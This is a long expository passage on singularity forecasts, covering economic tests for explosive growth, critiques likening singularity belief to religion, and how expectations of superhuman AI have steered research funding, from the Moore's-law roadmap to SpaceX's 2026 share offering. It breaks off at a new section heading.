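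Forecasters have reacted more strongly than the measurements justify. The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI has sped up research at one laboratory, and a single doubling has more than one plausible cause. However, these forecasts cover a short enough period to be proved wrong soon, an advantage few singularity forecasts have had.

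### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Explosive growth usually means something like 30% a year, which would double an economy in under three years. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs would appear in the statistics if growth were heading toward an explosion.

His argument starts from the fact that fast progress in computing has a small effect while computing is a small part of the economy. In simplified form, growth is a weighted average:

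g = s × g_I + (1 − s) × g_X

Here g_I is the growth rate of information inputs such as computers and software, g_X is the growth rate of everything else, and *s* is the share of income that goes to information inputs. If information inputs grow by 20% a year, everything else grows by 1%, and *s* is 5%, the economy grows by 1.95%. If *s* were 50%, it would grow by 10.5%. So an economic singularity requires *s* to rise.

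Whether it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily people can use information in place of other inputs. The ratio s/(1 − s) grows at this rate:

(1 − 1/σ) × (g_I − g_X)

With the same growth rates, *s* takes about 77 years to go from 5% to 50% if σ is 1.25, and about 31 years if σ is 2. If σ is below 1, *s* shrinks, and the slow inputs hold back the economy however good the computers become. People who expect explosive growth are in effect assuming that AI will raise σ, because a machine that can do any job can substitute for nearly everything a worker does.

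Nordhaus tested for the effects a high σ would have. Productivity growth should speed up, the price of capital goods should fall faster, and capital's share of income should rise at the expense of wages. Buyers should also spend a growing share of their money on information goods, even as prices fall. If the price of computing falls by 20% and people buy 30% more, spending on it rises by 4%. If they buy only 10% more, spending falls by 12%. Most of these predictions failed. Capital's share was rising, and information equipment was becoming a larger part of all capital, but so slowly that Nordhaus put a singularity about a century away or more.

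Later figures are also mixed. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, slightly below the average annual growth since 1947. Labour's share of output fell to about 54% in the same quarter, the lowest on record. Nordhaus's test requires a fall in this share, but it has been drifting down for decades, so AI is at most one cause. Spending on data centres makes the output figures harder to interpret, because it adds to output while it lasts, whether or not the finished data centres make anyone more productive.

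These figures predate the strongest models of 2026, and businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, so the figures don't rule out faster growth later. They show that AI can reach expert-level performance without immediate explosive economic growth.

Some sceptics' economic forecasts may also have been too low. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He based this on studies of what AI could do in about 2023, and today's systems can do far more. If AI adds one percentage point to growth every year, his estimate will be too low by a factor of more than ten, but the economy will still take decades to double.

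## Whether belief in the singularity is a kind of faith

Nordhaus listed observable signs that should appear before an economic singularity. Some critics doubt that many believers would change their minds if these signs failed to appear. They compare belief in the singularity to religious faith, because both can involve expecting the present world to end soon and people to escape death.

Calling belief in the singularity a faith can mean that it tells the same story as a religion, that people hold it without adequate evidence, or that it does for them what a religion does, such as giving life a purpose. A belief can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

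### Apocalyptic AI

The best-known version of the comparison comes from the religion scholar Robert Geraci. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) used the title phrase for popular books on robotics and AI that repeat the structure of early Jewish and Christian visions of a new world. He found in both alienation from the present world, hope for a new one, and transformed bodies to live in it.

Ancient apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a world in which evil made good people suffer. They hoped for a kingdom that God would cleanse of evil, which people would enter in glorified, angelic bodies. The AI authors feel alienated from the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They hope for a virtual world of intelligent machines, which people would enter by uploading their minds, or copying the patterns of their brains into a computer. An uploaded mind could live for as long as somebody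 kept making copies of it.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci draws mainly on books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough, and both expect intelligence to spread until the universe itself can think. They also consider this future inevitable, with evolution and accelerating technology leading to it. In their books, this strong technological determinism takes the place of apocalyptic writers' belief that God had planned the end of history.

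Almost all of these authors reject the God of the Bible. Geraci thinks their books gain authority by using themes of salvation that Western readers already know. He also credits them with being honest about it, since Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest".

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a more specific parallel with the Book of Revelation, in which Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world with a new one. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first turns the Earth into a paradise, and machines later replace biological life.

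The parallels count for more if they are rare outside religion. Marxists also find the present world alienating and expect a better one, so if those two elements were enough to make a belief religious, most revolutionary politics would be religious too. The expectation of new bodies for a life without death is much more distinctive, but not all the writers Geraci discusses share it. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, thinks people will add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The argument for an intelligence explosion, as Good and Chalmers made it, doesn't depend on any of the three elements, and whether people want to avoid aging has no bearing on whether its premises are true.

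Geraci's evidence that religion shaped these books comes partly from Japan. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, natural and manufactured objects can have sacred power, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Japanese writers on robotics have accordingly been less interested in escaping the body. The contrast shows that people can combine religion and robots in more than one way. It is weaker evidence that religion shaped the books, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and a fear of death that people everywhere share could produce both belief in heaven and the hope of uploading the mind. Syed Mustafa Ali, a critic whom Geraci and Robinson included in their symposium, objects that Geraci's account omits race and colonialism.

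### Salvation through technology

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the connection between religion and technology back to the Middle Ages. By his account, some medieval monks and philosophers came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble argued that later scientists and engineers inherited this Christian hope, including people who worked on nuclear weapons, spaceflight and AI. Campa (2018), in *Il culto della singolarità*, instead places the singularity among a series of Western attempts to replace the old religions, including Christianity, with a new one compatible with science.

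In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker describes a loose community around San Francisco whose members disagree about much but share a picture of people living forever in space with unlimited energy. He thinks this picture is wrong because it ignores physical limits, and harmful because people who expect technology to solve every problem can avoid hard political choices about how to live within those limits. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who reviewed the book, compares its subjects to the alchemists who promised Renaissance kings gold and eternal youth in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026).

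Becker's objection about limits is strongest against promises of unlimited energy and endless growth. It is weaker against superintelligence, because a machine could be far more capable than any person and still obey every physical limit. As Farrell notes, the book is about AI as an idea and contains little about how working systems perform.

### Belief without adequate evidence

Fideism is the view that people may believe something important without evidence, or even against it. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) accuse believers in the singularity of believing in it this way. They published the full version of the paper with Paul Bello in 2012.

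The Bringsjords consider beliefs that are both "weighty" and "unseen", such as the belief that God exists or that the singularity will happen within a century. They allow two respectable ways to support such a belief. A rationalist offers a deductive argument for it, and an empiricist has directly perceived what is believed in. They argue that the deductive arguments for the singularity fail and that nobody has seen one, so they conclude that the believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. They do not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

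This scheme leaves too little room for evidence that makes something probable without proving it. Climate scientists do not rely on faith when they forecast next decade's sea level, even though they can neither deduce it from premises that are certain nor perceive it today. Vinge similarly replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who think about future technology usually have to compare several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

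The direct evidence has also changed. In 2011 the Bringsjords argued that everyday observation counted against the singularity, because a bright toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. That comparison no longer holds, since GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. If computers' poor conversation was evidence against the singularity, this result must be at least weak evidence for it, though talking like a person is a long way from setting off an intelligence explosion.

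### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the name TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they believe drive the race to build AGI. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve the body and extend life. Extropians and cosmists want new kinds of minds to spread through space. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, whose community Yudkowsky founded, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible. Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

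Gebru and Torres made their full case in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that the goal of AGI has its roots in the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the movement's prejudices about race, class and disability persist among people building AI. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of trying to build one system that does everything. One historical link is Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley's views show one source of these ideas, but a movement can abandon its founders' opinions, so the claim about today's AI researchers needs evidence about those researchers.

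In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion". It offers immortality, a paradise without suffering and a literal heaven in space, and people who die too soon can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian and became a transhumanist after losing that faith. Their conversion shows that transhumanism can replace a religion for someone, but one case can't show how often this happens.

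Torres also distinguishes between believing that a digital future will come and believing that it should. According to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, the Google co-founder Larry Page believes both, and sees digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The distinction matters because people can believe that machines will inevitably replace humanity and still consider it a catastrophe.

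The strongest criticism of TESCREAL is that it groups people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer with friends at Anthropic, accepts that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in elections and free speech. But these shared assumptions don't amount to a creed, since an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

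Torres replies that these are family quarrels, which can be vicious because relatives have so much in common. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise told Religion News Service that the camps resemble rival denominations. This may describe the social scene accurately, but the label is less useful if it covers both the people racing to build superintelligence and the people campaigning to forbid it, because knowing that it applies to someone doesn't help predict which side they will take.

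The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the thesis is highly polemical and ignores parts of the history of AI that don't fit it. Brennan adds that the main dispute is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they believe about future generations. Without that belief about AI, longtermists might give climate change more weight than most people do, because so many of its victims are not yet born.

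### A church, a thought experiment and a Reddit study

A few people have openly worshipped AI, or at least declared that they intend to. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future. Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the church told the American tax authorities it would promote the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that something a billion times smarter than the smartest person could only be called a god, though not the kind that causes lightning or hurricanes.

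Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights organisation. He announced a revival in November 2023 and said a couple of thousand people were joining him. Even if that figure is right, far more people work in AI, so the church is poor evidence of what most of them believe.

Epstein considers a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk more influential. It appeared on LessWrong, the rationalists' online forum, and describes a future AI that tortures everyone who heard about it but did not help create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said it had harmed some readers psychologically. The punishment clearly resembles hell, but a frightening story can upset people who don't fully believe it, and the ban doesn't show how many readers changed their lives to please the AI.

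For some people, the singularity is part of an existing religion. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that he saw the Christian resurrection and the singularity as the same thing. Yet Cannon wrote in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the singularity is not itself a religion, only compatible with one. The two statements are consistent if the predicted event can have a religious meaning for one person and none for another.

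In *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious ideas about AI among ordinary internet users. They use "GPTheology" to mean treating ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. They searched six Reddit forums, including r/singularity and r/Christianity, for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. They collected top-ranked posts on each theme, with up to ten comments per post, and had 2,051 texts after removing duplicates and incomplete records.

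The researchers then used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements from the texts, an average of almost four per text. They repeatedly merged the most similar statements under model-written summaries and ended with 29 branching groups of related ideas. Some users hoped to upload their minds and escape death. Others had simulated conversations with dead relatives and called the experience a blessing. Christians on the forums debated whether AI might produce the Antichrist.

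The study shows that people use religious language about AI, but it can't show how common this is. Some of the search phrases, such as "I talk to ChatGPT every day", were not religious, but others included "worship AI" and "Church of AI", so religious language was bound to fill the sample. Chereș and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the religious framing arose naturally from the discussions. Many posts were also jokes. One user claimed to be polite to chatbots in order to be spared in the AI revolution, and a model told to find spiritual points may well find one there. To measure how widespread GPTheology is, researchers would need a random sample of posts about AI and human raters to separate jokes from sincere belief.

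### Whether faith guides AI companies

In the summer of 2026, several writers argued that beliefs like these influence the companies building AI. In a Washington Post opinion piece, *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) writes that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a "millenarian" goal, meaning that they expect an age of perfection. He compares their rivalry to a feud between sects. In his view, technology companies used to supply means to other people's ends, while AI companies treat superintelligence as an end in itself. As evidence, he cites an early text in which Yudkowsky, then a teenager, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

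Yudkowsky did influence the founders, and Religion News Service reports that Altman has called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. But Yudkowsky later concluded that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he turned against building it. His early text therefore shows what first attracted people to the project, and is much weaker evidence of what the companies want now. His change of mind also shows that even someone who had found the meaning of life in superintelligence could give up the goal when the arguments persuaded him.

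In *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, an essay for TIME, the religion scholar Liz Bucar (2026) uses the word "eschatology" for a person's beliefs, religious or not, about where the world is finally heading. She says everyone has one, including politicians of the left and right, and that it affects what they feel obliged to do today. Bucar argues that technology leaders' eschatologies are shaping AI out of public view. This is plausible, since a person who expects superintelligence to cure all disease will see delay as causing deaths. But if everyone has an eschatology, having one does not set AI companies apart, and her argument depends on showing which decisions would have been different under a different one.

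Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, goes further and describes a "cult of AI" whose members want machines to succeed humanity. She argues that officials now accept the cult's conclusion that AI will transform everything, while politely ignoring its stranger beliefs, such as mind uploading. She is right that these beliefs deserve scrutiny when powerful people hold them. However, people can expect AI to have large effects without sharing them, and economists who have never thought about uploading also expect AI to change work. Maréchal describes AGI as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent", but OpenAI's definition includes none of these qualities.

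A rival explanation to all three arguments is that companies build more capable AI because customers pay for it and competitors will build it if they don't. The best evidence for the influence of belief comes from the years before there was much money to make. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and several of the people who left it over safety founded Anthropic with backing from investors connected to effective altruism. Those decisions are hard to explain without beliefs about superintelligence. Today, companies acting on these beliefs would do mostly the same things as companies seeking profit, so outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more.

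### Replies to the comparison

A claim can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. In the 1950s, warnings that a war could destroy cities with fire from the sky sounded like the Book of Revelation, but hydrogen bombs could do this. People also dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Knowing why an idea appeals to people is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it can't replace the evidence.

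Critics can answer that prophecies of the end of the world have a terrible record. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares fears of AI with more than 200 dated predictions of the apocalypse. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who simply announces a date. It is less useful for estimating the risk from a new technology, because most of the failed prophets relied on scripture or revelation and had no testable theory of how the world would end. The record is also biased, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

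The argument for a singularity relies on ordinary causes, such as faster chips and machines that can do research. Unlike belief in God's plan, parts of it can be checked against measurements, because economists can estimate how quickly research gets harder and companies can measure how much of it AI does. The promise of personal immortality cannot be checked this way. It depends on the philosophical view, held by Kurzweil and Moravec, that a person is a pattern, so an exact copy of your brain would be you. A copy could behave exactly as you do, and no experiment, even with better computers, would show whether you had survived or a new person had begun with your memories. Two copies would also pose a problem for this view, since they could not both be the same single person.

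Many people who expect superintelligence are afraid of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a statement quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%, according to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026).

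Their fear is strong evidence against the view that belief in the singularity is wishful thinking. It does not refute Geraci, because ancient visions of the end were also full of terror. Gilman treats hope and dread as one phenomenon. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Eric Voegelin, who argued that Marxists and fascists tried to bring God's final judgement into ordinary history. But ancient believers were sure that the faithful would be saved, whereas Hubinger offers a probability and no guarantee for anyone. Gilman endorses the complaint that such probabilities have no method behind them. The complaint is fair, but it would be a strange one to make if they were prophecies.

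Neither religious faith nor technological determinism has to lead to the belief that AI will either make everyone immortal or kill them all. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, is a religious man who had a conversion experience in Jerusalem, and Gilman describes him as an unapologetic technological determinist. Kelly takes AI seriously, but he told Gilman that he finds it silly to think it must do one or the other. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects life to improve slowly and unevenly, with each improvement causing new problems.

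Kelly also thinks people recognise a singularity only afterwards. He argues that language was one, but that nobody who spoke the first words could have predicted that speech would reorganise human society. Since an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point, the AI singularity can seem imminent for as long as the curve lasts. This is a good explanation of why the excitement persists, but it isn't evidence that the middle course is the likely one, since a moderate forecast needs support just as an extreme one does.

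### Four tests

Arguments about whether belief in the singularity is a religion soon become arguments about how to define religion, so it is more useful to ask how particular people hold the belief. Others have more reason to trust a forecast if the forecaster revises the belief in response to evidence and gives a date that could turn out to be wrong. The belief may also give someone's life meaning and bind them to a community, which doesn't make it less likely to be true but does make it more painful to give up.

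Kurzweil has made dated predictions that can be proved wrong, and he has bet money on the first of them against Kapor. Few prophets have made claims that are so easy to test. It is harder to say whether he responds to evidence, because he has kept the same dates, 2029 and 2045, for about two decades. He may have been right all along, and other forecasters have recently moved towards his dates, but his record doesn't show what would change his mind. He also rated his own predictions far more generously than outside assessors did.

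The singularity clearly gives Kurzweil's life meaning. He has written that people need a new religion, and Epstein reports that he takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until the machines arrive. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* connects his hopes for 2045, including immortality and the return of the dead, to Christian theology. He has many readers and helped inspire organisations such as Singularity University, but his readers form a loose community because reading his books doesn't commit them to a shared way of life. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who interviewed him for *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, was unsure whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Kurzweil's belief is both, because people can check his forecasts about computing but not the view of personal identity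 behind his hope for the dead.

**Forecasters who publish dates** do much better on evidence. The AI Futures Project is the clearest example. In late 2025 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate later, to around 2030, because progress looked slower than in "AI 2027". A year later the project moved its dates sharply earlier after seeing signs of faster research. Revising a prediction is not enough to show that a belief responds to evidence. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and when he did not, some of them decided that the date was correct but the event had taken place in heaven. The AI forecasters moved their dates in both directions and gave reasons that other people could examine. Their forecasts can also be tested soon, although a single outcome does little to refute a probability.

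These forecasters most resemble a religious group in their sense of community. Many belong to the rationalist and effective altruist circles around San Francisco, where people share houses, jobs and friends. Religion News Service quotes Brennan on parties at which half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. The community tolerates fierce disagreement, but its members read the same arguments and may make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. The thousands of researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed don't share such a community, yet their median forecast also moved earlier. Social pressure among friends is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

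**Company leaders who promise abundance** are the hardest to judge, because their statements also help to sell something. Elon Musk told an interviewer that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, first took this as an economic forecast and then as a vision of paradise. Yet in 2036 anyone will be able to check whether people still work for wages. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Musk predicted that AI will be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years, which is vaguer because there is no agreed way to measure it. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest person by about 2025, and he did not withdraw the larger promise when that date passed.

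It is also unclear which public statements reflect what leaders believe. Kahn quotes the investor Peter Thiel calling Musk a "grandmaster of sales", which suggests that the promises are exaggerated. Coxon, by contrast, claimed that executives at AI companies sound calmer in the press than in private. Actions that require some personal sacrifice are better evidence of what leaders believe. Truthdig reports that Altman has signed up to have his brain preserved and expects people to upload their minds. He therefore appears to believe that at least part of the vision applies to him.

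Some people in the industry seem to find a purpose in the work beyond a salary. Creative Good's *The cult* (2026) quotes the head of a firm that tests AI models, who told the New Yorker that people say without irony that they want to build a "machine god". This is one person's impression, and a shared mission also helps a company recruit, so such talk may reflect hiring as much as faith. Musk's own business seems inconsistent with his promise that money will no longer matter. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and investors value the company at more than $2 trillion. Much of that value depends on profits it would earn after 2036, which would be of little use if he is right.

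## How expectations of superhuman AI steer research and investment

SpaceX's shareholders are paying today for profits that the company hopes to earn many years from now. Nobody can measure those profits yet, so investors have to rely on expectations. According to sociologists who study expectations, they can turn into plans that are hard to abandon. This can happen whether or not the expectations come true, so finding the process in AI does not show whether superhuman machines are coming.

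### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how expectations steer research in his doctoral thesis, *Promising Technology* (1993). Engineers promise that a technology will do something useful. If funders find the promise credible, they provide money, and the engineers then owe them results. The engineers divide the promise into targets, and other researchers and suppliers begin to plan around them. By then the promise has become a requirement, and people argue about how to reach the targets but seldom about whether to pursue them.

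Suppose a start-up tells investors that it will build a model that can do a week of office work unsupervised. The investors put in $1 billion and expect to see progress before they put in more. The company rents chips, hires people who know how to train large models and gives each team a test score to reach by spring. A supplier sees the orders and expands its factory. If an employee now thinks that a tool for assisting office workers would be better, it is too late to switch, because the company chose its chips, staff and tests for the model it promised.

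Van Lente later reviewed the field with Mads Borup and two other colleagues in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They describe expectations as productive, since they guide research, justify it to outsiders and attract investment. They also discuss Donald MacKenzie's observation that people slightly removed from research are often surer of it than the researchers. An expectation can become firmer as it passes from researchers to investors, who see the finished demonstration but not the failed attempts that the engineers remember.

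In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert explains why investors act on such expectations. A car insurer can estimate next year's accidents from millions of past ones, but someone who invests in a technology that has never existed has no such record, so there are no reliable odds. Beckert argues that investors then act as if one imagined future were going to happen. He uses the term "fictional expectations" because nobody can know yet whether they are true, not because they are false.

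### Moore's law as a timetable

Moore's law is the best-known case of a forecast that an industry turned into a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He projected from only a handful of data points that this would continue for ten years, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

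A chip factory needs machines, chemicals and testing equipment that take many suppliers years to develop. A supplier that finishes a machine two years early has no customers for it, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. Suppliers can solve this problem by working toward a shared date. From 1992 the American semiconductor industry brought engineers together to write a national roadmap, and in 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join.

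The roadmap listed, for each future year, how small chip features should be and what the tools and materials would have to do to make them. The engineers coloured an entry red if nobody knew how to meet it in manufacturing, and they nicknamed a large block of such entries the "red brick wall". As in van Lente's cycle, a forecast about components had become a list of research targets with deadlines, which universities, suppliers and funders could use to choose what to work on.

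The roadmap's 1994 edition scheduled chips with features of 0.18 micrometres for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought that date forward to 1999. Companies knew their rivals had read the same timetable, so each had a reason to beat it. The change fits the view that the roadmap sped the industry up, although the engineers may instead have been too cautious in 1994.

However, the shared expectation could not make every target reachable. Along with the industry's density forecasts, the 2001 edition included a forecast that processor clock speeds would pass 10 gigahertz by 2010. Chips running that fast would have produced too much heat, and clock speeds stayed below about 4 gigahertz. Density kept rising because engineers could still find ways to make transistors smaller, and because companies hired ever more researchers to look for them. The expectation helped to recruit and organise these people.

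Moore's law is at most a partly self-fulfilling prophecy. Smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, so manufacturers would have wanted them even without a roadmap, though the roadmap probably affected how regularly they arrived. Transistor density has continued to rise since the last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. By then, only a few companies still made the most advanced chips, and a shared timetable may matter most when many companies have to coordinate.

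### The singularity circle and the first AGI companies

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about superhuman AI quickly. Within a few years Yudkowsky had come to see this as dangerous, and the institute began some of the earliest research on the safety of superintelligence, studying how to give such a machine the right goals.

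From 2006 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was one of its main donors. In 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on "machine super intelligence" and had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel for the title of a book. (The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on military technology.)

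Hassabis and Legg hoped that Thiel would fund them. According to the journalist Cade Metz in *Genius Makers* (2021), Hassabis met Thiel at a party connected with the conference and talked about chess instead of the company, which won the founders an invitation to present their plan. Thiel's fund and Elon Musk both invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million.

It made sense for DeepMind to look for money at a singularity conference, where investors were likely to expect superhuman AI already and would not need persuading that the goal made sense. Most investors had little reason to be interested, because DeepMind had no product and did not expect one soon. This is some of the clearest evidence that belief steered investment, since in 2010 investors had no revenue and little progress to judge by.

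Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in 2015 with several researchers, partly because Musk feared what Google might do with DeepMind. The potential benefits and harms of human-level AI were both reasons to start a laboratory. In its founding announcement, quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, OpenAI wrote that "it's hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society" and equally hard to imagine the damage it could do.

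OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, shows how a promise about AI can create requirements for research and funding. The charter stated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It argued that OpenAI could influence AGI only if it was itself at the cutting edge, and that this would take substantial resources. The mission therefore became a reason to build the most capable systems and to raise money for them. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, because donations would not cover the cost.

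These links show who met whom and what they wanted, but not what would have happened without them. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have found another backer or started a few years later. The Singularity Institute shows that belief alone achieves little. It promised the most important invention in history but never spent more than a few million dollars a year in its first decade. Large sums came only after someone had working systems to show.

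### What SpaceX told its investors

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. According to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, for a total of about $75 billion. Maréchal, who describes belief in AGI as a cult, contends that a major part of the pitch depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence.

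SpaceX's own wording is more careful. The overview of the AI industry in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to the "potential emergence of artificial general intelligence", which together with AI agents would sharply increase the demand for computing. SpaceX also expects AI systems to "augment, accelerate, and … likely surpass unaided human cognition", and describes an industry converging on "recursive self-improving learning", which uses a great deal of computing. The company thus presents the intelligence explosion as a reason to expect customers for data centres.

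Elsewhere in the document, which is meant for people buying shares, SpaceX describes AI as amplifying human minds rather than replacing them. One passage repeats Bloom and colleagues' finding that Moore's law takes ever more human effort to sustain, and adds that AI could reverse this trend by helping small teams of engineers. Believers in an intelligence explosion respond to the finding with the same argument.

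SpaceX's market estimate is more ambitious than its wording. The company estimates the total market for its businesses at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of this, or 93%, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Business applications make up $22.7 trillion. For comparison, the whole American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. The estimate has no separate entry for AGI, but it is hard to see how businesses could spend so much on AI unless it did much of the work they now pay people to do. Maréchal is therefore right that the pitch relies on extremely capable AI, but overstates how firmly SpaceX promised AGI.

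The AI business is still small compared with this estimate. In 2025 it had revenue of $3.2 billion, including revenue from the social network X, and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

| SpaceX's businesses in 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
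| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

AI brought in 17% of the company's revenue but received 61% of its capital spending, a share that rose to 76% in the first three months of 2026. The company earns its money from satellite internet but puts most of its new investment into AI, the business with the largest promised market.

SpaceX also turns forecasts into requirements, much as van Lente described. It tells investors that the world will have to spend $7 trillion on data centres by 2030 to meet expected demand for AI, a figure that matches one in a report by the consultancy McKinsey. SpaceX argues that the Earth cannot supply enough electricity for such growth, so data centres will have to move into orbit, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight. It expects to begin launching orbital data centres as early as 2028.

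SpaceX's long-term ambition is to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At the planned 100 kilowatts per metric ton, that is one million tons of satellites annually. Starship rockets carrying 100 tons each would have to make 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day. The annual target is roughly 135 times the total mass SpaceX had launched by March 2026, which was about 7,400 tons. SpaceX says it could succeed commercially at much lower volumes, such as 10 gigawatts a year, but even this would require about 1,000 flights annually.

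In an earlier filing, SpaceX also warned investors that its plans for orbital data centres and for settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technology, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American securities law requires such warnings, so they don't show that the managers privately doubt the plans, but they do mean that investors had been told about the uncertainty when they bought shares.

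Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the share sale depended more on expected growth and investors' deference to Musk than on the existing business. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking, buyers would pay about 94 times its 2025 revenue. Some investors may have wanted the rockets and satellites and regarded AI as a gamble that came with them, since revenue from satellite internet and related services grew by half in 2025 and SpaceX launches more than 80% of the mass that reaches orbit. The valuation therefore does not show how much buyers were paying for AI.

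### More than $3 trillion in commitments

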